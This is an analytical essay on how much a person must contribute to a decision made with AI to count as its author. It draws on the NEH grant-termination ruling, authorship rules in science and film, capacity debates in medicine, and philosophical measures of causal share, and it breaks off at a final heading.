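# Degrees and thresholds of human contribution in decisions made with AI

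## What it means to share in making a decision

When a person and an AI system make a decision together, the person's part can range from nearly all of it to just a signature. For example, the system may sort applications and draft the reasons for each decision, while an official reads the drafts, changes a few and signs. How much of the result is the official's own decision? And is there a minimum amount of work or judgment below which it isn't the official's decision at all, even if the official signed it?

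Whether a person shared in making a decision can affect credit, blame and legal rights. ASA, CSSA, and SSSA (2026), three American societies for agronomy, crop science and soil science, call authorship the currency of scientific careers. They warn about ghost authorship, where someone who did the work goes unnamed, and gift authorship, where someone who did little or none of it is listed as an author. A person who signs what an AI system worked out can look a lot like a gift author. People who lose a grant or a job to a bad decision also want to know who was responsible. United States copyright protects only what a human created, so the human contribution can determine whether anyone owns a work.

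*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), an article on copyright, patents and tort (the law of civil wrongs), proposes that the law stop asking how much the human contributed and treat human and AI contributions as functionally equivalent. Where people have kept reasonable records and still can't separate who did what, the law would presume that authorship belongs to the human who directed the work or the organisation that commissioned it. The article argues that tests of "meaningful control" only bring back line-drawing that doesn't work. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) calls the difficulty of separating contributions "contribution dissolution" and holds that it is becoming a normal condition of work with AI.

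The worry is fair for an essay that has gone back and forth forty times between a writer and a chatbot. It is less convincing for decisions that offices make in bulk, which often leave a record of who supplied what. The proposed presumption is also rebuttable, and anyone rebutting it will presumably have to show how small the human part was, which raises the same question again.

### Contributing and being the author

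A *jointly produced decision* is one whose content and adoption depend on both a person and an AI system. A *contribution* is anything a party does that helps bring the decision about or shape its content. This broad definition includes writing the criteria, scoring an application, and pressing a colleague to approve the list quickly.

*Authorship* of a decision means having made it, which takes more than contributing to it. How much more is disputed. Authorship may come in degrees, or it may require some minimum contribution.

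Scientific publishing has had to decide how much someone must contribute to count as an author. Marymount University's advice to writing teams sets out the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which most academic journals follow. An author must meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the design of the work or to its data, draft the text or revise it critically, approve the final version, and accept accountability for all of it. Someone who gathers half the data but never sees the draft is a contributor, not an author. A head of department who approves the final version without having done any of the work is not an author either, and an official who only signs a decision is in much the same position.

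The last of the four conditions causes a problem when the rules are applied to decisions, because it makes answering for the work part of being its author. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on generative AI in the arts, also treats authorship as a position of accountability. This makes sense for a journal, since editors need someone to contact when the numbers look wrong. But if whoever answers for a decision is by definition its author, nobody can ask whether that person also made it, and people will often want to ask this when AI is used at work.

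### Authorship, responsibility and liability

It helps to distinguish authorship, moral responsibility and legal liability. Authorship is about who made the decision. Moral responsibility is about who deserves praise or blame for it. Legal liability is about who must answer for it under the law, for example by paying or by restoring things to how they were. Often all three fall on the same person, so people seldom separate them.

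A decision can be issued in the name of someone who did not make it. In early April 2025, the recipients of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, received letters ending their funding. The grants were worth more than $100 million, and the letters bore the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reviewed the emails, spreadsheets and testimony and found that McDonald had not made the decision.

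Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh had. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created in 2025 whose official role was to advise agencies on cutting spending. NEH staff had already rated the grants by how much they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and a few related subjects. Fox looked for more grants to end among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He then copied the replies into the spreadsheets he used to build the final list. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed in McDonald's signature and sent them.

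McDonald did object, writing to Fox on April 1 that funding should continue for any project whose stated rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the advice. McDonald testified that he hadn't known about ChatGPT.

McMahon also gave weight to the fact that McDonald, who testified that he had been the final decider, couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't. That seems to me moderate evidence at best that he hadn't made the decision. Agency heads often approve things on trust. NEH's chairs had accepted its expert council's recommendations on new grants more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them, and nobody concludes that those chairs had stopped deciding. McDonald's case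 is different because when he disagreed, the grants ended anyway.

Legal responsibility was a separate matter. The government argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE staff had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the replies, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The government was liable for adopting them, whoever or whatever had written them. McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. NEH was among the losing defendants even though its chairman hadn't made the decision, and the plaintiffs had sued the individual officials only in their official capacities.

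The court did not need to settle the question of moral responsibility. One might blame McDonald for letting others use his name, or give him some credit for trying to save a few of the projects, but neither judgment would mean that he made the decision.

The case also shows that people can make a decision without having the right to make it. Congress had given authority over NEH's grants to its chair, and the people who chose which grants to end had none. McMahon needed to know who had exercised power because the plaintiffs said the wrong people had exercised it. A court hearing a different claim might have looked for different evidence. The case is now on appeal before the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, and the appeals judges may interpret the law differently.

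People still credit and blame whoever signs a decision. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a reference entry from Middle Tennessee State University, describes McDonald as cancelling the grants himself, based on information from subordinates. People's judgments of authorship and responsibility also tend to move together. *What Makes Creation Human?* cites findings by Formosa and colleagues (2025) on creative work, which show that as a creator gets more outside help, people see that creator as less of an author and less responsible. This doesn't depend entirely on whether the helper is a human or an AI system. The two judgments can still differ in particular cases. *When No One Owns the Judgment* describes one in peer review, which it calls responsibility without ownership. A reviewer who submits an assessment that an AI system largely formed would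 be an example.

### What a decision says and whether it takes effect

A person can contribute to a decision's *adoption*, meaning whether it takes effect, or to its *content*, meaning what it settles and on what grounds. Signing and sending a decision are part of its adoption, while setting criteria, assigning scores and giving reasons are part of its content. Someone can have complete power over one and very little over the other. For example, an official may have to sign a document for it to take effect but have shaped nothing in it, and a consultant may write every criterion but have no say in whether anyone applies them.

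In the NEH case, ChatGPT had no power to end a grant, but it supplied a good deal of the content of the decisions. How much is harder to say than the ruling suggests. McMahon wrote that DOGE had defined the criterion, which was whether a grant related to DEI. Fox did choose those words, but he never told ChatGPT what "DEI" meant, and he admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term. ChatGPT's output was yes for a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans. It was no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read war literature, and the reason given was that this project "focuses on veterans". Fox's prompt contained no rule for telling the two apart, so ChatGPT's output determined much of what the criterion meant in practice.

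This hardly mattered for liability, because adopting the replies was enough, but it matters a great deal for authorship. If choosing a vague word makes a person the author of everything a system then does with it, a person can become an author by doing very little. But the choice must contribute something, because otherwise people who set policy and leave the details to others wouldn't be authors of much either.

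Adopting a decision can itself be split between people. Fox sent the letters, and McDonald's name made them look official. A signature is usually good evidence that the signer adopted the decision, but in this case someone other than McDonald had typed it.

### One decision and many

A person's contribution can be assessed for one past decision or averaged over many, and the two results may be very different. Suppose an official approves 99 AI recommendations unread and then spends a week writing the hundredth decision alone. Her average contribution is small, but it doesn't describe any of the hundred decisions, because she contributed almost nothing to the first 99 and everything to the last.

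People often have to infer how a single decision was made from a series of decisions, because the series is what they have on record. McMahon did this when she noted that neither Fox nor the government could point to any grant where Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. She took this as a sign that no meaningful review had happened.

Unbroken agreement doesn't prove that, because a careful reviewer who shares the system's view will also agree every time. Fox did testify that he agreed about particular grants, including one for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction. But he testified later, in a lawsuit, and his testimony can't show what he considered when he made the list. How the two men worked is stronger evidence. Cavanaugh testified that they read the short descriptions in the spreadsheet and didn't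 open the grant applications.

Whether to assess human contribution across many decisions or in a single one depends on who is asking. An auditor checking whether an office supervises its AI system needs to see the full set of decisions. A rejected applicant cares about one decision, and gains little from hearing that officials occasionally overrule the system in other people's cases.

### A grants officer and 100 applications

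In a simpler, invented case, a grants officer and an AI system decide 100 applications. The officer writes two of the five scoring criteria, and the AI supplies the other three and every score. The AI recommends funding 50 applications and rejecting 50. The officer reverses six of the recommendations, three in each direction, and signs all 100 decisions.

| | Officer funds | Officer rejects | Total |
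|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends funding | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| AI recommends rejecting | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

She clearly shared in adopting the decisions, since she signed every one. Her share in their content varies. In six cases she reversed the AI's recommendation, and unlike McDonald's objections, her reversals stood. The other 94 outcomes match the recommendation, though two of the criteria behind the scores were hers. Her reversals left the totals unchanged at 50 funded and 50 rejected, so anyone who looked only at the totals would miss them.

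The record doesn't show how much weight each criterion carried, why she reversed those six, who would have decided if she had been away, or how closely she read the other 94 files. An officer who studied all 100 files and agreed with the AI on 94 would produce the same table as one who opened six and signed the rest unread. Most people would say the first officer made far more of the decisions.

A person asked how much of the work on a decision made with AI was hers may overestimate her share, as coauthors of scientific papers have done. *Ensuring Equitable Intellectual Credit*, LTER's guidance for ecological researchers, reports a study by Nelson and colleagues (2020) that added up coauthors' estimates of their own shares in ten manuscripts. The totals ranged from 117 to 258 percent. An AI system wouldn't give an estimate of its own to add to hers, so an overestimate might go unnoticed.

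Other measures start from what happened. *Causal share* is how much the officer did to bring an outcome about, compared with the AI and any other causes. *Counterfactual dependence* is whether the outcome would have been different if her contribution had been absent or different, so assessing it requires deciding what to imagine in place of her contribution. A measure from information theory gives, in bits, how much knowing what she did reduces uncertainty about the outcomes. *Control over features* concerns which properties of a decision she could settle, so that they followed her own choices and reasons.

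## Whether authorship comes in degrees, has a minimum, or both

Any of these measures might show that the officer contributed very little to a particular decision. She might then be a minor author of it or not an author at all, depending on how authorship is related to contribution.

Suppose that some measure expresses each party's contribution as a number between 0 and 1, and that the officer's number and the AI's add up to 1. There are three main views about what would make her an author:

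1. On the *scalar view*, authorship rises with contribution. Anyone who contributes something has some authorship, and no number between 0 and 1 matters in itself.
2. On the *threshold view*, there is a minimum. A party at or above it is an author, a party below it isn't, and no author is more of an author than another.
3. On the *threshold-then-share view*, a minimum decides who is an author, and authors then have larger or smaller shares depending on what they contributed.

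Here is how the views come apart in three invented cases, with the minimum set at 0.25:

| Officer's contribution | Scalar view | Threshold view | Threshold-then-share view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Slight authorship | Not an author | Not an author, no share |
| 0.30 | More authorship | Author | Author with a share |
| 0.60 | Still more authorship | Author | Author with a larger share |

On the threshold-then-share view, the officer's share also depends on whether the AI can be an author. If it can, an officer who contributed 0.30 has 30 percent of the authorship. If only people can be authors, she has all of it, because there is no one else to share it with. Being the only author therefore doesn't mean she did most of the work. If she contributed only 0.10, which is below the threshold, and the AI can't be an author, the decision has no author. Some people will find that absurd, while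 others will think it fairly describes a decision she merely rubber-stamped.

Philosophers have discussed the same structures in debates about moral status, which is how much a being matters morally. *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status* (Floris and Timmer, 2025) distinguishes scalar views, nonscalar views and hybrids. In one hybrid, moral status comes in degrees below a threshold and is equal for all beings above it. The equivalent for authorship would be to rank contributors who fall short of authorship by how much they did, and to treat all authors as equals.

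### Different kinds of minimum

An *absolute* minimum requires a certain contribution, whatever anyone else did. A *relative* minimum requires more than the other party contributed. The grants officer wrote two of the five criteria, which might be enough to meet an absolute minimum. If the test is whether she wrote more criteria than the AI, she fails it by two to three. (Counting criteria is crude, since one of hers might carry most of the weight.)

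Relative minimums have some odd results. If a colleague had written two of the AI's three criteria, the officer would have contributed more than the AI, two criteria to one, without doing any more work. A rule that requires contributing more than the other party also rules out co-authorship between two parties, since only one of them can meet it. Two parties can share a decision only if the minimum is absolute or a less demanding relative one, such as a fifth of the largest contribution.

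A minimum can also be *fixed* or rise with the stakes. With a fixed minimum, the officer has to do as much to be the author of a $5,000 grant decision as of a $5 million one. Medical ethicists have argued for decades about whether a similar minimum should rise with the stakes.

### All-or-nothing status on a graded basis

Authorship need not come in degrees, even if contribution does. Exam marks, for example, come in degrees, but a student either passes or fails.

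John Rawls used this kind of structure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to explain why people are equally entitled to justice although their abilities differ. He based their equality on a *range property*, which something has in full as long as its underlying features fall within a certain range. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the centre. For Rawls, the relevant range property in people was moral personality, which depends on the capacity to form a view of what is worth pursuing in life and the capacity to understand and act on principles of justice. He thought that "the overwhelming majority of mankind" had enough of both.

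Andersson (2022), in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, collects critics' objections that Rawls gave no independent reason for choosing moral personality, and no reason for ignoring differences above the minimum. If a capacity is valuable enough to give someone a status, having more of it would seem to be worth more. Andersson replies that Rawls was concerned only with fair terms of cooperation, so the capacities that matter are the ones people need to take part. He adds that differences above that level depend on morally arbitrary factors, such as natural talent. *The problem of equal moral status* rejects the critics' assumption more generally, arguing that a valuable property can call for a response without more of the property calling for more of the response.

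Andersson's point about arbitrary factors doesn't apply well to authorship, because how much work someone put into a decision isn't arbitrary in the way being born clever is, and people often want to know it. His point about purpose applies better. If people want to identify an author so they can ask her for reasons, it may be enough that she knows them, and extra work may not matter, but it matters a lot when they want to give credit. A range property therefore suits some uses of the word "author" better than others.

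In medicine, *decision-making capacity* is a yes-or-no status of this sort, which patients need to accept or refuse treatment for themselves. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008; major revision 2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the four abilities that almost all theorists include: communicating a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning about them. People have these abilities to different degrees. The verdict still has to be yes or no, because nobody can "sort of" have authority over a decision, and staff need to know whether to follow the patient's choice or turn to someone else.

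That reason is weaker for authorship. Capacity determines who may make a decision that is still open, but authorship concerns who made it. Once a grant has been refused, for example, no one needs to know whose choice to follow.

The minimum for capacity may need to rise with the risk. In *Re T*, an English case about refusing treatment, the court held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. One assessor judged that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. After a speech and language therapist explained that certain foods posed less of a choking risk than staff had thought, a psychiatrist judged that she had it. The two assessors might have disagreed whatever the risk, but several psychiatrists in the study described setting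 a higher threshold when the stakes were higher.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications on the question. Of these, 22 supported a minimum level of capacity that rises with risk. Another 12 supported only the weaker idea that assessors should want better evidence of capacity when more is at stake, and seven endorsed neither. Supporters most often appealed to existing practice and to the need to balance patients' freedom against their welfare. Many critics called the approach paternalistic.

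Critics also point out that abilities don't change with the stakes. Hawkins and Charland give the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, and is just as good at it when a place at chef school depends on the result. Another worry is that a patient might count as capable of accepting a safe, life-saving treatment but not of refusing it, because refusing is much riskier.

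Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, accepts part of this worry. He argues that the authority to make a choice must include the authority to say either yes or no, but that a choice with a dangerous option can still require more ability than a choice without one. He recommends that people stop using "competent" as a yes-or-no term. Instead, they should ask directly whether the patient ought to have the final say, and openly weigh her abilities alongside the risk, her values and how invasive it would be to overrule her.

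Separating these questions also helps with authorship. Suppose the officer gives the same careful hour to a $5,000 application and a $5 million one. Perhaps she should have spent longer on the larger one. But if an hour's work made the first decision hers, the same work seems to make the second hers too. The stakes affect how much work she *ought* to have done. They may also affect how much evidence an auditor should want that she did it, which is the weaker idea from the medical debate.

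### Taking away one input at a time

One argument for the scalar view starts from the small steps that can separate full authorship from none. Suppose the officer's work on a decision consists of 1,000 small inputs, such as choosing a word in a criterion or checking a figure in a budget, and the AI takes them over one by one.

1. An officer who supplies all 1,000 inputs is the author of the decision.
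2. If an officer who supplies a certain number of inputs is an author, so is an officer who supplies one fewer.
3. A thousand steps of this kind lead from an officer who supplies everything to an officer who supplies nothing.
4. Therefore, an officer who supplies nothing is an author.

The conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false too. The first looks safe and the third is just counting, which leaves the second. But rejecting it seems to commit us to an exact cutoff, where an officer with, say, 412 inputs is an author and one with 411 isn't. That is hard to believe. On the scalar view there is no such cutoff, because each step takes away a little authorship until none is left.

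But the same reasoning applies to far too many other words. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Few of them conclude that there are no heaps, or that one grain is a heap to a very small degree.

Philosophers have several standard replies, and a defender of the threshold view can use any of them. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that there is an exact line but we can't know where it is, so authorship might really end at 412. Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. Authorship ends somewhere on each of these, so it is true that it ends somewhere, but no single number is the end point on all of them. Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. The second premise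 is then very nearly true at each step, and the small errors add up over a thousand steps.

This last reply resembles the scalar view but differs from it. "She is an author" might be half true of an officer with 400 inputs and completely true of officers with 700 and 1,000, whereas on the scalar view the officer with 1,000 must be more of an author than the one with 700. So the continuity argument shows at most that the minimum is blurry, not that there is no minimum.

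Floris and Timmer think that calling a threshold vague is not an adequate defence of it. They call a threshold vague if there is a range of cases with no fact about which side they fall on, and arbitrary if nobody has a good enough reason for putting it at one point rather than another. They argue that the vague range has edges, which will also be arbitrary. Some theorists of vagueness would deny this, because the edges might be vague too. Floris and Timmer's other objection, which is harder to avoid, is that vagueness is fine when little depends on it, as when a parent tells a child to come in when it gets dark, but is a poor basis for treating two nearly identical cases very differently.

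The second premise has another weakness, separate from vagueness, because it treats the officer's inputs as all alike. If one of them is her power to reverse the AI's recommendation, removing it could matter more than removing 500 spelling corrections. Floris and Timmer point out that we can explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, whereas no natural law explains why moral status would begin at a particular level of ability. A threshold for decisions may sometimes have an explanation. McDonald's objections changed nothing, which is a reason to draw a line at his case without counting inputs. This reason won't settle every case, since the power to reverse a recommendation can itself be weak or strong.

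### Reasons for having a minimum

A common argument for a minimum is that someone has to be answerable for a decision. If an AI system did nearly all the work and six people did a little each, a rejected applicant might find that none of them can explain the decision.

But a minimum doesn't guarantee that anyone meets it, and in this example the decision might have no author. A more direct solution is to make one official answerable for each decision whatever her contribution, which is compatible with the scalar view. The ruling on the NEH grants shows that the law can hold a body answerable for classifications that ChatGPT supplied. In a related debate about science, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, holds that AI systems can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, but Levy (2024) argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*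 that authorship doesn't require responsibility.

The argument's remaining claim is that an author should be able to give the reasons for a decision. That depends on what she knows, which often doesn't match how much she contributed. An officer who has just read the AI's draft closely may explain it better than a colleague who wrote one of the criteria last year and forgot about it.

People also feel that trivial input shouldn't count as authorship. Someone who corrects a misspelt name in a rejection letter didn't make the decision to reject. A defender of the scalar view can say that this person is an author to a tiny degree, and that we don't use the word for tiny degrees, just as we don't call a slightly warm bath hot.

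This is less convincing for the technician who restarts a crashed server so that the decisions can go out. His contribution was large in one sense, because there would have been no decisions that day without him, yet he isn't their author to any degree. The natural response is that only some kinds of contribution count towards authorship, such as shaping the grounds of a decision or choosing to adopt it. But that requirement restricts the kind of contribution without setting a minimum amount.

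The objection to granting authorship for trivial input is strongest when authorship brings a fixed benefit. For example, someone who did 1 percent of the work on a paper may get the same full line on a CV as every other author. One solution is to set a minimum contribution, and another is to change the benefit.

A final argument for a minimum is that institutions need a yes-or-no answer. An appeals office deciding whether to hear an appeal has to know whether the officer made the decision, and it can't use an answer like "about 30 percent." Defenders of the scalar view can accept this and still deny that authorship has a natural minimum, because the office is choosing a cut-off for its own purposes, as parliaments do with the voting age. Some institutions also manage without a yes or no, such as courts that divide a work by percentages in some copyright disputes.

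Opponents of minimums often add that any line would be arbitrary. Ebert (2018) makes this objection in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* to lines between beings with full moral status and the rest, because an insignificant difference in mental capacity ends up making a momentous difference in status. The voting age shows why an arbitrary line is sometimes tolerable. Hardly anyone thinks it should be 3 or 30, so the choice is arbitrary only within a few years in the late teens. A 17-year-old also only has to wait, whereas someone who falls just short of being an author may never get another chance.

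Floris and Timmer accept that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary but argue that we can't do without them. They propose that crossing a threshold should make only a moderate difference to status, and that any large difference should depend mostly on how far apart two beings are. The threshold-then-share view can work like this if an author who barely meets the minimum gets only a small share. But it can work badly if the minimum is 0.25 and only people can be authors, because an officer's share then jumps from none to all when their contribution rises from 0.24 to 0.25.

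### Degrees of responsibility

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a scalar account of responsibility that faces the same demand for a verdict. In *Mechanical Choices*, he ties responsibility to whether someone could have chosen or acted otherwise, and holds that this ability comes in degrees. Suppose Alan eats a slice of cake although he most wants to stick to his diet. Moore asks how much stronger Alan's desire to refuse would have had to be for him to refuse. Alan was quite able to refuse, and has little excuse, if a slightly stronger desire would have been enough, but he has a good excuse if even an overwhelming desire would have failed. Moore applies a similar test to intentions, asking how firmly someone would have had to hold one in order to act on it.

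Criminal courts must still convict or acquit. Moore says that they attach a yes-or-no remedy to something that varies continuously, and that choosing the cut-off takes "some seemingly arbitrary stipulation". Courts have sometimes softened this yes-or-no choice. In the Scottish case of *HM Advocate v Dingwall* in 1867, the judge invited the jury to convict the defendant of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind. Many legal systems now have a defence of diminished responsibility.

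The philosopher Alex Kaiserman agrees with Moore that responsibility comes in degrees, but disagrees about what those degrees depend on. Suppose a neuroscientist is secretly monitoring Alan's brain and would make him eat the cake if he showed a strong desire to refuse. He shows no such desire, so she does nothing. Alan would have eaten the cake however strongly he had wanted to refuse, and Moore's account treats this as an excuse. But the neuroscientist played no part in what happened, so it is hard to see how she could make Alan any less responsible.

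One possible fix is to ask what Alan would have done if his own traits had stayed the same, which leaves the neuroscientist out. Kaiserman responds with a case in which the backup is inside Alan, as a dormant compulsion that would have taken over if he had badly wanted to refuse but had no influence on his actual choice. Alan still seems fully responsible. Kaiserman concludes that the degree of responsibility depends on what actually caused the action, and in particular on how much the person's reasons, and the absence of reasons against it, contributed.

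A similar case can arise in a grants office. Suppose a director would have overruled an officer who tried to reject a favoured applicant. The officer studies the application, decides that it deserves the money and funds it, so the director never steps in. The applicant would have received the money whatever the officer did, but she still seems to have made the decision.

Kaiserman also compares causing something with authoring it. He says nobody can author a book "a lot", but someone can contribute a lot, along with others, to authoring one. So a person either is or isn't an author, but authors can contribute different amounts. This resembles the threshold-then-share view, except that it doesn't include a minimum amount. On Kaiserman's account, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a group of factors that were together just enough to produce the outcome, so a very small contribution could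 qualify. Anyone who wants a higher bar for authorship needs a separate reason for it.

### Papers and films

Scientific journals require more. The four conditions of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) set an absolute minimum, so a biologist who meets them is still an author even if a colleague does ten times as much. The first condition, a "substantial" contribution, is vague, and the committee leaves it to researchers to apply. It also tells them not to disqualify someone who meets this first condition by denying her the chance to work on the draft or approve it.

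The ICMJE conditions don't set each author's share. Readers used to guess it from the order of the names, which means different things in different fields. Many journals now also use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles, including conceptualization, formal analysis, software, supervision and writing the original draft. A journal can also record whether someone's part in a role was lead, equal or supporting. CRediT isn't a test for authorship, but combined with the ICMJE conditions it gives something close to a threshold-then-share system, although the shares are descriptions and don't have to add up to 100 percent.

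A similar record for the grants officer might list her as supporting on the criteria, absent from the scoring and lead on the final review. A rejected applicant would learn more from it than from a single percentage. But its accuracy would depend on the honesty of whoever filled it in, since "lead on the final review" could mean she spent an hour on each file or ten seconds.

Scientific papers also don't always follow the minimum for authorship. *In Reply to Ross and Bibler Zaidi*, a letter defending a study of authorship, reports that more than half of the respondents acknowledged that authors on recent papers hadn't met the ICMJE conditions. The letter also argues that applying the conditions strictly could shortchange people who deserve more than a mention in the acknowledgements. Recording the roles of people who fall short of the minimum would help with that problem, but it wouldn't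 stop others from being listed as authors without meeting the conditions.

Philosophers of art have debated whether authorship depends on the size of a contribution. On the traditional auteur theory, a film has a single author, usually the director. Tollefsen and Bacharach (2010), in *We Did It*, describe how Berys Gaut, Paisley Livingston and others came to argue that a film can have several. Hundreds of people may work on a film, and most of them aren't its authors, so this view needs a way to decide who counts. Gaut includes actors, composers and others whose work makes a real difference to the film's artistic qualities. Livingston puts more weight on whether people intended to make the work together and had compatible plans.

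Tollefsen and Bacharach use *joint commitment*, an idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, to distinguish co-authors from mere contributors. People who are jointly committed to making something owe it to each other to do their part, and none of them can call off the commitment alone. A co-writer who adds only a few scenes may share the commitment to make a film as a work of art, while a set builder who works on it for months may not.

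The choice between these accounts can determine whether an AI system counts as a co-author of a decision. On a test like Gaut's, a system that supplied three criteria and every score would have a serious claim to be a co-author, unless a further rule excluded it. On Tollefsen and Bacharach's test, it would have to be able to owe the officer something and hold her to her own commitments. If it can't, the two of them are not co-authors, however they divide the work. The officer might still be the sole author, with the AI as a contributor, but the joint commitment test doesn't specify how much she would have to do to qualify.

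## Causal share: whether one party can be more of a cause

One way to measure the officer's part in a decision is by how much she did to cause it, compared with the AI. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of measure in connection with moral responsibility. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein uses *proportionality* for the principle that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they helped cause it. Intentions and duties also affect responsibility, so she compares people who are alike in those respects.

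A matching principle for authorship would give the scalar view a way to assign numbers, but only if causal contributions come in amounts. In some cases they clearly do. When two friends lift a heavy dictionary onto a shelf, the stronger one may take more of the weight. A grant decision involves no such physical quantity, and even where there is one, it can be the wrong thing to measure. Bernstein describes a scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for testing, and a politician who then gets into the control system and presses the launch button. The scientist uses far more energy, but the politician seems more responsible for the launch. Bernstein accepts that the politician's malice explains part of that. In another of her examples, which doesn't involve malice, two soldiers must each press a button to launch a weapon, and one presses hers by dancing on it. She uses more energy than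 the other soldier, but she doesn't seem to be any more of a cause.

In the grants office, the AI produced 500 scores, five for each application. The officer wrote two criteria, reversed six recommendations and signed her name 100 times. The AI did far more of the work, but volume of work may be as poor a measure of causal share here as energy is in a rocket launch.

### Being necessary and being enough

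Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* sets out two more promising ways to compare causes. On the *necessity criterion*, a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being necessary for the effect, so that the effect wouldn't have happened without it. On the *sufficiency criterion*, a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being enough, in the circumstances, to produce the effect on its own.

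In her example, a cook makes a dish with black beans, though any beans would have done, and cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The beans make up more of the dish and do better on sufficiency, while the cilantro does better on necessity.

Bernstein finds a similar conflict in a pair of murder cases. In *Victim*, two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot the same person, and either bullet alone would have killed him. *Hardy Victim* is the same except that the victim is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him.

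| | Was each shot necessary for the death? | Was each shot sufficient for the death? |
|---|---|---|
| *Victim* | No | Yes |
| *Hardy Victim* | Yes | No |

Each assassin in *Victim* seems to have done the whole killing, whereas each assassin in *Hardy Victim* did only part of it. That suggests the assassins in *Victim* contributed more. But either assassin in *Hardy Victim* could have saved the man by not shooting, which neither could have done in *Victim*, and that suggests the opposite ranking. Bernstein supports this second ranking with a case in which five soldiers must all press a button to fire a weapon at a group of children. Four press it, and the fifth saves the children single-handedly by refusing.

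She doesn't choose between the two rankings. She concludes that people use more than one idea of causation when they judge responsibility, and that there is no clear rule for which one to use.

On either ranking, each assassin's share depends on luck, since neither knows how tough the victim is. An officer's share can also depend on luck. If a deputy with equal authority happens to approve the same grant on the same morning, the officer's approval is no longer necessary, even though she did what she would have done anyway.

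### Contributing to a cause

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, holds that something either is or isn't a cause, just as someone either is or isn't an author, but that causes, like authors, can contribute different amounts. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together, but Alice contributes more if her arms are longer. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can together cause a crash, and the drunkenness may contribute more.

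He measures contribution by how close each cause came to producing the effect by itself. Take a group of causes, C₁ to Cₙ, that were together just enough for the effect E, with none to spare. Then:

contribution of C₁ = P(E | C₁) ÷ [P(E | C₁) + P(E | C₂) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

P(E | C₁) is the probability of the effect E given the cause C₁. If drunkenness made a crash 60 percent likely and the storm made one 20 percent likely, their contributions would be 0.75 and 0.25. This measure is a version of the sufficiency criterion, and the contributions within a group add up to 1.

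The result depends on which factors we treat as background. Kaiserman points out that the driver's share gets smaller if we also count the design of the tyres and the slope of the road as causes. Correlations can also distort the probabilities. He imagines a committee whose members are more likely to vote yes when they are happy. One member is happiest in winter, and her colleagues are happiest in summer. When she votes yes, it is probably winter, so her colleagues are less likely to vote yes and the motion is less likely to pass, even though her vote counts as much as theirs. His remedy is to ask how likely the motion would be to pass if someone *made* her vote yes.

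The same problem arises in a grants office, where a strong application makes both the AI and the officer more likely to favour it. The two could therefore agree on 94 of 100 cases without either having influenced the other.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a simpler measure, which counts how many groups of causes each party belongs to. Kaiserman illustrates it with a company committee whose chair has two votes and whose other three members have one each. A motion needs three votes to pass. All four vote against replacing some outdated equipment, and the equipment later injures an employee. No member could have changed the result alone.

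Four groups of votes were each just enough to carry the motion. Three of them paired the chair with one ordinary member, and the fourth consisted of the three ordinary members. The chair belongs to three groups and each ordinary member to two, which makes nine memberships, so Braham and van Hees would give the chair 3/9 of the causal contribution and each ordinary member 2/9. Kaiserman's formula instead gives separate figures for each group. If everyone had an even chance of voting yes, the chair's contribution in a group with one ordinary member is about 0.58, and the ordinary member's is 0.42.

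Counting groups works badly when there is only one group, because each member then gets an equal share. If the crash required both the drunkenness and the rainstorm, each gets half, however drunk the driver was. Likewise, if a grant needs both the AI's recommendation and the officer's signature, each party gets half whether the officer spent a week on the file or a second, so the share doesn't reflect how much work she did.

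### Shares that need not add up

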